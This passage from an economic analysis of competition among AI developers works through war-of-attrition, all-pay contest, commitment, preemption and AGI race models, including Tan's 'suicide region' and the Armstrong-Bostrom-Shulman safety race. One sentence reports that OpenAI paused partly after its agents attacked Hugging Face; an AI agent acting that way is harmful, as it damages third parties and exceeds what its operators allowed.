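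The argument fails if the firms are unsure of each other's reserves, as AI developers are. A developer can also sell shares or borrow, so its endurance depends on what investors think of its chances, and it has good reason to appear able to last for years.

### When the larger firm leaves first

In 1985 the economists Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff showed that in a declining industry, the larger of two firms can be the first to quit a war of attrition. In their model, each firm must either run at full capacity or close, and the smaller one can survive alone in a market too small for the larger one.

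In a small example, the small firm has one unit of capacity, the large firm has two, and each unit costs 10 a year to run. The price is A minus three times the total capacity in use. A starts at 19, so both firms just break even with all three units running, and then falls by 1 a year.

| Year | Both stay: small firm, large firm | Small firm alone | Large firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −2 | 5 | 4 |
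| 2 | −2, −4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | −3, −6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −4, −8 | 2 | −2 |

From year 3 the large firm cannot make a profit even as a monopolist, so it will leave by then. In year 2 the small firm would therefore accept a loss of 2, because it will earn 6 once the large firm has gone. The large firm knows this and would leave in year 2. The small firm would then also accept a loss of 1 in year 1, since it would earn 10 later. The large firm gains nothing by waiting, so it leaves in year 1, as soon as the two together lose money.

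AI differs from this industry in several ways. Most obviously, demand for AI is growing. A large AI company can also shrink gradually by ordering fewer chips or renting out spare ones. Ghemawat and Nalebuff later modeled firms that could shrink gradually and found that the larger firm cuts its capacity first, until it is the same size as the smaller one. Size may also reduce unit costs, because a company with more customers can spread the cost of training a model across them. If the large firm in the example paid 6 per unit instead of 10, the small firm would leave first.

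The result would matter more for AI if demand fell sharply after the data centres were built. A developer with little capacity and a few loyal customers might then survive in a market too small to support a large one, provided the smaller developer could stop paying for ever larger models.

### Sky and British Satellite Broadcasting

British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) and Rupert Murdoch's Sky fought a war of attrition in British satellite television that ended without a bankruptcy or a straightforward exit. BSB, a consortium of media and other companies, won the official licence in 1986 and planned to use its own satellites and a new transmission standard. Sky rented space on a Luxembourg satellite, used existing technology, and began broadcasting in February 1989. BSB was late and did not start its satellite service until spring 1990.

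Sky and BSB required different equipment, and few households would buy both. Each company therefore expected the market to eventually support only one of them. They bid against each other for Hollywood films, which raised both companies' costs. By the autumn of 1990, common estimates put Sky's losses at about £2 million a week and BSB's at perhaps three times that.

Suppose, for illustration, that the market was worth £600 million to whichever company had it alone. In the mixed equilibrium, BSB would quit at a rate of 2/600, or 0.33 per cent a week, and Sky at 6/600, or 1 per cent. The contest would last 75 weeks on average, and the companies' combined losses would average £600 million, the full value of the market. Sky would leave first three times out of four, even though it was losing less. But if both companies had known that BSB would run out of money first, BSB should have left at once.

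Neither happened, probably because neither company could tell how long the other would last. BSB was losing money faster but had wealthy shareholders. Sky had lower costs, but its parent company, News Corporation, was struggling with its debts. BSB also had little to gain by leaving, because its satellites and receivers had few other uses.

On 2 November 1990 the companies announced a merger on nominally equal terms, which created British Sky Broadcasting. Sky's managers ran the new company, which kept Sky's satellite system and later sold BSB's satellites. In effect, BSB left the market in exchange for a share of the merged company.

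The war of attrition explains why both sides could accept this. With two firms left, each expects to gain nothing by fighting on, so almost any division of the monopoly profit is better. Private information helps explain why they took so long, since proposing a merger suggests that a company is short of money, and its rival may then wait.

Two AI developers with heavy losses would have a similar reason to merge. But their customers need no special equipment and can use several models at once, so each has less reason to think only one can survive.

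### The race to AGI as an all-pay contest

Two economists have modelled the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, with a formula close to Tullock's. Team i invests x_i and its rival invests x_j. Team i wins with probability

a_i × x_i/(b_i + x_i + x_j),

where a_i is the highest chance its technology could ever give it and b_i is the difficulty of the research. Because the problem is hard, it is possible that nobody wins.

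Each team wants to maximize its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. If the prize is worth 100 and each unit of investment costs 1, team i breaks even when the two teams together invest 100 × a_i − b_i. The economists call this limit the competition coefficient.

If a stronger team has a = 0.8, a weaker one has a = 0.6, and b = 20 for both, their coefficients are 60 and 40. The stronger team invests 60 and has a 60 per cent chance of success. Total investment is already above the weaker team's limit, so the weaker team would lose money on any amount and stays out. With more than two teams, only the team or teams with the highest coefficient invest.

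The result changes if the stronger team wants profit. Alone, it would invest only 20, which leaves room for the weaker team to compete. In equilibrium, the stronger team invests 15 and the weaker team, which still wants the best chance of winning, invests 25. The weaker team then has a 25 per cent chance of success, and the stronger team has a 20 per cent chance. A cautious, profit-seeking leader can therefore draw a more determined rival into the race.

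The two economists concluded that an AGI race would never have many competitors, noting that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patents in areas such as machine learning. Few firms do compete at the frontier, but they include OpenAI and Anthropic, so patents were a poor guide to which firms would compete. The model's more specific prediction, that all but the strongest team stay out, assumes that the leader will invest until its expected profit is zero.

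A tax on the winner lowers every team's limit. In the example, a 25 per cent tax cuts the stronger team's investment from 60 to 40, and a 75 per cent tax cuts it to zero. The economists propose a tax that rises with the danger of the winning system. They also propose that governments reward useful results short of AGI. This would increase investment, because a team that missed the main prize might still earn something.

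### Scarce power and long delays

Analysis from the British bank Barclays moved from one of these games to another in the autumn of 2026. In September its analysts argued that permits could become the next bottleneck for data centres and make existing computing power more valuable, according to 赵's *美国AI算力的下一个瓶颈* ("The next bottleneck for American AI computing power"). They cited a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre near their homes, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power station.

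In October, Barclays saw the companies' rush to borrow as a Prisoner's Dilemma, according to *AI交易何时止跌？* ("When will the AI trade stop falling?") by 李. Each company wants to borrow before investors have had enough of AI debt, but when they all hurry, they push up interest rates for everyone. Meta gave other companies' fundraising plans as a reason to raise money early.

After the November midterm elections in the US, Barclays' credit strategists wrote that the AI race was changing from a Prisoner's Dilemma into a war of attrition, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI交易何时企稳？* (2026) ("When will the AI trade stabilise?"). Voters had backed limits on data centres in 44 of 47 local ballots, and the governor-elect of Texas had promised to pause new approvals. The strategists expected construction to become slower and more expensive but not to stop, because most decisions are local and developers can move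 projects to friendlier states. They thought that companies with strong finances could survive the delays, and that sites that already had power would become more valuable. They considered the most exposed companies to be neoclouds, which are newer firms that rent out AI chips, and developers whose data centres were still at the planning stage.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma all the companies keep building, while in a war of attrition some leave, and reserves help determine which. The rush to borrow also fits a war of attrition, since a company that raises money early can last longer and may make it more expensive for its rivals to stay.

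Delay also raises k, because a company pays interest and staff while it waits for a permit. In the symmetric model, this would make the weaker firms give up sooner without reducing the total waste. When power is scarce, companies that already have sites with power can stay in more easily, but they can also leave more easily because they could sell or rent those sites at a better price. 华尔街见闻 also quotes a Deutsche Bank analyst who thinks that SpaceX, which rents out computing power, could charge more if American capacity grew more slowly.

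Market prices in the following weeks were consistent with the Barclays view. 金融界's *AI交易急转！巴克莱：2026年至今已融资4620亿美元* (2026) summarises a Barclays report of 1 December, which found that neoclouds had lost 51 per cent of their market value since the end of September, although forecasts of their revenue were still rising. Investors seemed to doubt the companies' finances more than the demand for their services. The extra interest lenders wanted on Oracle's ten-year bonds over safe debt rose from just over 2 percentage points to nearly 3.7, while for Microsoft it rose only slightly.

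But these prices reflect which companies investors expect to struggle, and do not show that any has dropped out. Many neoclouds supply the frontier developers rather than compete with them directly. If one fails, a developer that rents from it may lose capacity, while another may be able to buy its chips cheaply. If there is enough demand to repay every survivor, companies are competing to see who can afford to wait for it, rather than for a single prize.

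### Several prizes and fewer rivals

Contests become less wasteful when losing is less painful. Suppose that two equal firms compete for 100, but the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. Each is sure of 30, so they fight only over the remaining 40. Total spending falls from 100 to 40 in the war of attrition and the all-pay auction, and from 50 to 20 in the Tullock contest. (The economists' reward for results short of AGI has the opposite effect because it adds new money and does not come out of the winner's share.)

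With more firms, the amount wasted depends on how the prizes are divided. In an all-pay auction among equal firms, each firm's expected profit is the value of the lowest prize. If three firms compete for prizes of 50, 30 and 20, each expects 20, and together they waste 40 of the 100 at stake. If the prizes are 50, 50 and nothing, they waste the full 100, even though two of the three win. As in Chicken, room for a second developer may not help if a third is also competing.

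Coalitions can reduce waste too, but only if the partners agree in advance how to divide the prize. Four equal firms in a Tullock contest for 100 spend 75 in total. If they form two pairs, and each pair acts as one firm and shares its winnings, they spend 50. If the winning partners instead compete for the 100 in a second Tullock contest, they spend 50 on it. Winning the first contest is then worth only 50 to a pair, so the two pairs spend 25 in total on it. Total spending across both contests is 75, the same as without coalitions.

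Mergers avoid this problem, but they mostly help the firms that do not take part. When two of five firms in a Tullock contest merge, the merged firm earns 6.25, less than the 8 they earned separately, while the profit of each of the other three rises from 4 to 6.25. Unless it also cuts costs, a merger of two equal firms raises their combined profit only when there are three or fewer firms in the contest. The last two firms gain the most from merging, because they keep the whole 100 instead of earning a combined 50 in a Tullock contest or nothing in a war of attrition. A competition authority has most reason to forbid that merger, because it leaves customers with a single supplier.

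## What committing first changes

In a war of attrition, both firms pay for months of competition before one gives up. A firm could avoid most of that cost by convincing its rival at the start that it would never leave. Committing first can do this in a game of Chicken, but only if the rival sees the commitment, believes it, knows that it would be costly to reverse, and has not already made its own.

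### One firm moves first

In the earlier entry game, a firm earns 100 if it is the only one to stay, and each firm loses 50 if both stay. Suppose firm A now decides first, and firm B sees A's decision before making its own.

Backward induction starts with B. If A has stayed, B would lose 50 by staying, so it leaves. If A has left, B stays and earns 100. A can work this out in advance, so it stays to earn 100 rather than nothing, and B leaves.

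When the firms chose independently, both stayed in 44 per cent of cases and both left in 11 per cent. Neither outcome occurs when A commits first. A's expected profit rises from 0 to 100, while B's remains at 0, as in the mixed equilibrium. B would have preferred a coin toss to decide which firm got the market.

B might try to stop A by announcing that it will stay whatever A does. But once A has stayed, B would lose 50 by carrying out this threat, so A should ignore it. The threat would work only if B had already made backing down worse for itself than staying, and in that case B would be the firm that had committed first.

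Moving first changes nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the second developer races whatever the first has done, so the first races too. In a Stag Hunt, the first developer can commit to restraint, and the second will then prefer restraint as well, so both get the outcome they like best. In a Prisoner's Dilemma or in Chicken, the rival would respond to the same commitment by racing, and would win.

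### How to make a commitment that works

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains how people can gain by giving up some of their choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, a refusal to go higher is not convincing. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

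The bet fails if the seller does not know about it, or has already made a similar bet never to accept less than $19,000. It may also fail if the seller can reach the third party. The third party will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so they might release the buyer for a small fee. For this reason, Schelling warns that contracts are often weaker commitments than they seem.

A contract for computing power could work like the bet if an AI developer must pay for it even after leaving the race. Suppose such a contract would make A lose 60 by leaving. Even if A were certain that B would stay, it would rather stay and lose 50 than leave and lose 60. B therefore leaves, and A earns 100 without paying the penalty.

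A penalty of 30 is too small to have this effect, because A would still leave if it were sure that B would stay. In the mixed equilibrium, the contract makes A worse off. A still stays 67 per cent of the time, but B now stays 87 per cent of the time, and A expects to lose 30. Risk dominance, however, favours A, because A now loses only 20 more by colliding than by leaving. The contract will help A if it makes both firms expect A to stay, so A has a reason to publicise it.

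### Capacity that keeps a rival out

Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979; journal version 1980) studies how an established firm can influence what a newcomer expects to happen after entering. In the model, the established firm builds capacity first. It can add more later but cannot get its money back, so it will sell more after a newcomer arrives than it would if it still had to pay for the capacity.

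Suppose the price is 130 minus the total quantity sold. Each unit of capacity costs 30 to build, and each unit sold costs 10 to produce. The newcomer must count both costs, or 40 a unit, while the established firm counts only the 10 until its capacity runs out. If the newcomer enters, the results are as follows.

| Established firm's capacity | Established firm sells | Newcomer sells | Price | Newcomer's profit before its entry cost |
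|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 900 |
| 45 | 45 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 506 |
| 48 | 48 | 21 | 61 | 441 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 400 |

A monopolist that did not fear entry would build 45 units. If entry costs 450, a newcomer would enter against 45 units but not against 48. By building 48, the established firm keeps the market to itself and earns 2,016. That is slightly less than the 2,025 an unthreatened monopolist earns, but far more than the roughly 1,013 the firm would earn if it built 45 and shared the market.

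Building 60 units of capacity keeps out no more rivals than building 50, because the firm would leave the last 10 idle if a newcomer entered. If entry costs only 350, no amount of capacity will deter it. A threat to use idle capacity is not credible if using it would lose money. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that this was Dixit's correction to the economist Michael Spence, who had argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to keep rivals out.

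The model fits AI in one respect, because a company that has already paid for its chips can serve another customer cheaply. But capacity deters only a rival that would barely break even. Alphabet's president says customers want more computing power than all the companies can supply. If so, one company's new data centre will hardly reduce another's profits.

Developers that leave the race also avoid the large cost of training the next model. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Ramey adds costs of this kind to Dixit's model and finds that they help the newcomer, which can drive the established firm out by committing to a large capacity. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to build less capacity at the start. An early lead in data centres may therefore be weak protection against a well-funded later rival.

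### When the rival does not see the move

Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and are bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible positions. Two developers that sign long contracts in the same month could make the same mistake. If each firm must commit now or leave without seeing the other's choice, they are back in the original game of Chicken, with a 44 per cent chance of a collision. They also can no longer withdraw with little loss when they discover the mistake.

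In such a situation, a firm can benefit from being unreachable. If everyone knows that the firm cannot receive news of its rival's commitment, they also know that the news cannot deter it.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that the first mover loses its advantage if the second mover's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. Suppose B is certain that A will leave, so B plans to stay. A source that is right 99 per cent of the time then reports that A has stayed. Because B was certain that A would leave, it concludes that the source is wrong and stays anyway. A can foresee this, so it leaves, as B expected.

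In Chicken, A staying and B leaving is also an equilibrium, with or without noise. So A can still win, but moving first no longer guarantees it.

The result depends on B being completely certain about A's plan. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage if the noise is small. In the experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. A little noise is probably not a serious problem for AI developers.

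The effort needed to check a commitment may matter more. Morgan and Vardy (2013) find in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, if the second mover must pay even a small amount to observe the first move, the payoffs are the same as if it could not observe the move. Learning that a rival has announced a data centre takes almost no effort, but finding out whether the rival could cancel it may take a lot of work.

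### Competing to be first

So far, we have assumed that A moves first. If both firms can choose when to commit, each will try to commit first.

Suppose a new market will open on a known date, and the first firm to build a data centre for it will earn 100. The second firm will earn nothing, and building early costs 10 for each month the centre stands idle. If firm A plans to build on the opening date, firm B can build a month earlier and earn 90. Firm A would then prefer to build two months early and earn 80. This continues until one firm builds ten months early and earns nothing, the same as its rival.

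If the second firm can still earn 40, the competition stops sooner, when the first firm builds six months early. The first firm then earns 100 − 60 = 40, so neither would rather be in the other's place. Economists call this rent equalisation, where "rent" means profit above the ordinary return. Building too soon has cost 60, the full value of the first mover's advantage.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) prove in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of preemption equalises profits between two firms, but not necessarily among three or more. They also find that if a firm gains little enough by preempting, both firms can wait and adopt the technology late, which is the best symmetric outcome for them. In the example, if building a month early won a firm only 5 in extra business because its rival would soon catch up, the gain would not cover the cost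 of 10, so both could wait.

Developers buy capacity repeatedly, and models of repeated investment differ on whether competition uses up the profits. In Riordan and Salant (1994), firms adopt a series of new technologies and compete on price. One firm makes every adoption, but its total discounted profit is zero. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that when demand is volatile enough, firms invest together at the socially best time, and that in many realistic cases they keep their profits. Demand for AI is hard to predict, so a race to build data centres need not use up all of the winner's potential gains.

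### Releasing a model too early

Preemption can also affect when a company releases a model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, assumes that a model steadily improves until its developer releases it, and that the first of two firms to release gets a larger share of the market. In Qi's numerical example, that share is 70 per cent. A firm without a rival would wait 2.40 units of time, when its model would have 91 per cent of the highest possible quality. With a rival, the first release comes at 0.38, when quality is only 32 per cent.

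Rents are equalised again here. Releasing first at time 0.38 and releasing second at time 2.40 are each worth about 0.21, on a scale where a perfect model released immediately to the whole market is worth 1. A firm that could wait until 2.40 and still be first would earn 0.50.

Qi says that both firms release at 0.38, but that does not follow from the payoffs. A firm that released at the same time as its rival would get half the market and earn only 0.15, so it should wait until 2.40. Qi also argues that a compulsory delay between finishing a model and releasing it would make firms finish sooner, with worse models. But in the equations, the delay reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so it should not change when firms finish.

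### Racing despite the danger

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up AGI development when AGI might cause a catastrophe. Real options theory, which assigns a value to the right to postpone an investment, suggests that they should wait. The more uncertain the result of an irreversible investment, the more an investor can gain by waiting to learn about it.

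In Tan's model, two states can deploy AGI. D is again the damage from a catastrophe, and I is the investment, which only the state that deploys pays. The system is safe with probability π. It is then worth V in total, and the second state gets a share S of that. The expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- being second: SπV − (1 − π)D

As in the RAND model, the shared danger cancels out when a state compares the two. Deploying first is better than being second when

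V > I/[(1 − 2S)π].

But deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys only when

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20 and S = 0. A state then prefers to be first if V, the value of AGI, is above 1.25, but deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At V = 4, for example, the first state expects to lose 1.8 and the second expects to lose 4, so each would rather be first. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 11.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25.

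A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Being first then lowers the expected damage by 2, which is more than the investment costs. The state would therefore deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified competing in roughly this way.

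Sharing the gains would reduce the pressure to go first. If the second state received 40 per cent, the lower limit would rise from 1.25 to 6.25. With an equal split, neither state would have a reason to go first. Making the first state alone liable for some of the damage would also help. An additional liability of 10 would raise the lower limit to 3.75.

Tan's comparison depends on each state expecting the other to deploy if it does not. At V = 4, a state sure that its rival would wait would get 0 by waiting and −1.8 by deploying, so waiting would be its best reply, as in a Stag Hunt. The comparison also uses the same chance of safety for both states, but elsewhere in the model that chance rises with time. If the rival would take another year to deploy, letting it go first would be safer.

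Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses and expects that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise the estimate of D. OpenAI's partial pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face is some evidence against this, though OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own system.

### Waiting for the rival to find out

In Tan's model, a state that waits learns nothing useful from its rival's catastrophe, whereas a company in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) can watch its rival's product fail and avoid the same mistake.

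The model has two firms and two periods. A firm that deploys in the first period discovers whether its technology is safe, and can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits runs a private test, which may miss a fault. It also sees how its rival's product performed, which is more informative if the two technologies are similar. If the first firm's product was safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the second firm enters.

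Suppose first that private tests are perfect. Each period, a safe product earns 1 from the whole market, while an unsafe one costs 1 in liability. A firm that deployed alone in the first period would keep 80 per cent of the market. The technologies have a correlation of 0.5. The paper's formulas give these results.

| Chance that a technology is unsafe | Expected loss from deploying early alone | Later gain from being first | Equilibrium |
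|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.107 | Both deploy early |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.098 | Both deploy early, or both wait |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.084 | Both wait |

In every row, the firms would earn the most in total if both waited for the test. In the first row, each firm deploys early whatever the other does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to. A firm that joins its rival faces half the expected loss of deploying alone, because the two share the market. Choi and colleagues attribute this case to the fear of missing out.

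The opposite problem can arise when tests are imperfect and the technologies are so similar that one firm's experience shows whether both are safe. Suppose a technology has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch 75 per cent of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps only 60 per cent of the market. Each firm's expected profit is then as follows.

| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
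|---|---|---|
| **Firm deploys early** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Firm waits** | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 0.07, although each would have earned 0.10 if both had deployed. This is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the firms lose out by being too cautious. Choi and colleagues find that society still does best when both firms wait, provided that an unsafe product would do enough damage and the second period does not count for much more than the first.

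The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a rival can learn from the leader's mistake. Going second has advantages when a faulty product causes limited harm and the company can withdraw it. Tan's assumptions are more realistic for a system that nobody could switch off.

### Are data centres and contracts real commitments?

Developers announce their largest projects publicly, so rivals can see them. But an announcement does not bind a company, and Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta could build more slowly if it had to. A signed contract is more binding, but how much more depends on its terms for cancellation, delay and subletting, which companies seldom publish in full. The contract for the first DC-10 order appeared to commit McDonnell Douglas to building the plane, but the company could still have withdrawn.

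Resale also weakens a commitment. While computing power is scarce, a developer may be able to get out of even a very large contract at little cost. In a glut, the same contract would be much harder to get out of, just when the firms most needed one of them to leave.

A data centre commits its owner to having computing power but not to developing frontier models, because the owner could stop training its own models and rent the building to a rival. Specialised staff and a public promise to lead the field might be harder to abandon, but rivals cannot easily judge how much either is worth.

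It is also hard for the largest companies to commit first because they all plan and sign contracts in the same years. By the time one makes a commitment, its rivals have usually made some too. Their situation is closer to Schelling's crossed letters than to a driver throwing away the steering wheel while the other driver watches. A new contract might still deter a smaller developer that has not yet ordered its next data centre.

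Schelling's warning about the third party applies especially well to OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of their suppliers are also their rivals. A supplier that wanted a developer to leave the race could offer to cancel the payments the developer would still owe after leaving. The supplier would lose that income, but it would regain the capacity for its own models and have one fewer rival.

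## What a bigger prize for finishing first changes

In the RAND model, a bigger prize for finishing first can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it never leads to Chicken, because a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues mention the opposite assumption, that a second accelerating country does add danger, as a possible extension but do not work it out. The calculation below adds that assumption to their model, and its results are not theirs.

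### When the second racer adds danger

Let c₁ be the loss to each country if only one accelerates, and c₂ the loss to each if both do. As before, the first to finish gets A, the second gets B, and x is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline beats one that accelerates. The country that chooses the row then has these expected payoffs.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
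| **Country keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c₁ |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c₁ | 0.5A + 0.5B − c₂ |

Acceleration adds the same amount to a country's expected winnings whatever its rival does. Call this amount g:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Two conditions determine which game the developers are playing. If its rival holds back, a developer that accelerates brings on a loss of c₁, so it is better off accelerating if g is greater than c₁. If its rival accelerates, accelerating too raises the loss from c₁ to c₂, so it is better off doing so if g is greater than c₂ − c₁.

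| | g below c₂ − c₁ | g above c₂ − c₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **g below c₁** | Harmony | Stag Hunt |
| **g above c₁** | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Chicken is possible only if the second racer adds more danger than the first, so that c₂ is more than twice c₁. If the second racer adds less, a growing prize changes the game from Harmony to a Stag Hunt and then to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original model c₂ equals c₁, so g is always above c₂ − c₁ and only the right-hand column applies.

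Suppose B = 20, x = 0.25, c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 40. The race is Harmony while A is below 60, Chicken when A is between 60 and 140, and a Prisoner's Dilemma above 140. In the Chicken range there is a mixed equilibrium in which each country accelerates with probability

(g − c₁)/(c₂ − 2c₁).

| A | Game | Each accelerates | Both accelerate | Each country expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Harmony | 0% | 0% | 35 |
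| 80 | Chicken | 25% | 6% | 43.8 |
| 100 | Chicken | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| 120 | Chicken | 75% | 56% | 43.8 |
| 180 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 60 |

As the value of AGI rises from A = 100 to A = 140, both countries become worse off, because the harm from extra collisions outweighs the gain from a bigger prize. Above 140 their payoffs rise again, since both are already racing and the damage can't grow. But even at A = 180, both would do better if neither accelerated, because each would get 100.

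If the countries can settle which one yields, the loss stays at 10 throughout the Chicken range and jumps to 40 once A passes 140. Committing early to race also stops working then, because the rival will no longer yield.

As in the original model, raising the payoff for second place helps as much as shrinking the first prize. With A at 100, raising B from 20 to 70 lowers g from 20 to 7.5. The game becomes Harmony, and each country's expected payoff rises from 45 to 85.

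The same thresholds can also produce a Stag Hunt. If c₁ is 30 and c₂ is still 40, this happens when A is between 60 and 140. The bigger the prize, the more confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do so itself. It must think its rival is at least 25 per cent likely to hold back when A is 80, 50 per cent when A is 100, and 75 per cent when A is 120.

A bigger prize does less harm in a commercial contest than in one that risks catastrophe, because it offsets part of what the firms lose if both stay in. It does not reduce the damage from a catastrophe. In the earlier market with room for one winner, two firms each spent 200 to compete for 300. Each stayed 67 per cent of the time and lost 50 if both stayed. If the prize rises to 360, each stays 89 per cent of the time but loses only 20 if both stay. Above 400, both can stay and expect a profit.

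### How much danger is enough?

Two separate projects do not automatically satisfy the condition for Chicken. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each country 200, and one accelerated project has a 5 per cent chance of causing it, so c₁ is 10. If two projects fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 9.75 per cent, and c₂ is 19.5. That is slightly less than twice c₁. (In the forum game described earlier, independent failures could produce Chicken, but there a side gained more by building alone than by matching a rival.)

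If the two projects use similar technology, c₂ falls further. Choi and colleagues note that developers increasingly use the same methods and adapt a small set of underlying models, so their systems may have the same faults. If the two projects' failures had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one failed would be about 7.4 per cent and c₂ would be 14.8. With perfect correlation, c₂ would be 10, as in the original model.

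For c₂ to equal 40, the chance of catastrophe with two racers must be 20 per cent. If failures are independent, each project's risk must then rise from 5 per cent to about 10.6 per cent when it has a racing rival. The case for Chicken therefore depends more on whether a close rival makes each developer more careless than on the number of dangerous systems. Several published models examine that question by assuming that safety work slows developers down.

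### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in a journal in 2016, is the earliest of them. In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

The three researchers represent the prize with a number, e, that they call enmity. It measures how bad a team thinks losing to another team would be, compared with a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

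Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the solution for teams that know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and let s be the safety the leader chooses. The second team could just overtake the leader by choosing a safety of s − Δ, and would then get s − Δ on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose the highest s at which overtaking isn't worthwhile:

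s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

With a lead of 0.2 in a winner-take-all race (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The chance falls to 50 per cent when e is 0.4, and when e is 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

The average risk before any team's capability is known also depends on the number of teams. The table assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, on a scale where full safety sets a team back by 1.

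| Teams | e = 1 | e = 0.6 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 72% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% | 69% |
| 5 | 92% | 86% | 79% |

Adding teams increases the danger because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. *Racing to the precipice* points out that extra teams and extra enmity are especially dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. If capabilities ranged up to 2 instead of 0.5, skill would matter more, and two teams in a winner-take-all race would face a 42 per cent risk instead of 83 per cent.

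In this model the loser's system never causes the disaster, but the loser's presence still makes the world more dangerous, because a leader without a rival would choose full safety. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.4, a second team that visibly withdrew would raise its own payoff from 0.3 to 0.6, and the leader's from 0.5 to 1. That is a strong reason to yield, but it depends entirely on the leader responding with more safety. The second team would gain nothing if the leader did not notice the withdrawal or had a third team just as close behind.

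### Giving part of the prize away

Bova and colleagues use the same equations to test a "windfall clause", a pledge by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose firms pledge half the prize and regard a donation to the chosen causes as half as bad as a disaster. In a winner-take-all race, the pledge lowers effective enmity from 1 to 0.67, and a leader with an advantage of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.3.

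The firms can gain from giving the money away. With two firms and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, this raises the average chance of avoiding disaster from 17 to 25 per cent and each firm's expected payoff from 0.083 to 0.125, even after the donations. If they pledge the whole prize, the race is completely safe and each firm's expected payoff is 0.5.

The last figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions that no firm needs the profits to pay for computing power and that every firm keeps the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. The calculation is better evidence for sharing some of the prize than for expecting firms to give up all of it.

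### A decisive contest for a small prize

A firm's incentive depends on both the size of the prize and how much a slightly better system improves its chance of winning. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) separates the two.

Polborn starts with physicists who worried during the Second World War that a large enough atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, each player chooses how powerful to make its technology, and a catastrophe happens if any player passes an unknown threshold that is the same for all.

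Once the most reckless player has chosen its level of risk, a rival can match it without adding any danger. Matching improves the rival's chance of winning, so in any equilibrium where no player randomizes, all players choose the same level. The keenest player determines that level because it is the most tempted to go further.

A player's chance of winning is its power raised to a number α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. With α = 3, a player that is 10 per cent more powerful than its only rival wins 57 per cent of the time. With α = 30, it wins 95 per cent of the time. Call the value of winning π, measured against a catastrophe that costs 1. If danger rises in proportion to power, the chance of catastrophe with two players is

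1/[1 + 4(1 + π/2)/(απ)].

For π = 0.1, meaning a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, this gives 6.7 per cent when α is 3 and 42 per cent when α is 30. For any positive π, everybody chooses maximum recklessness if α is large enough, so a winner-take-all contest in this sense can be ruinous even without a large prize.

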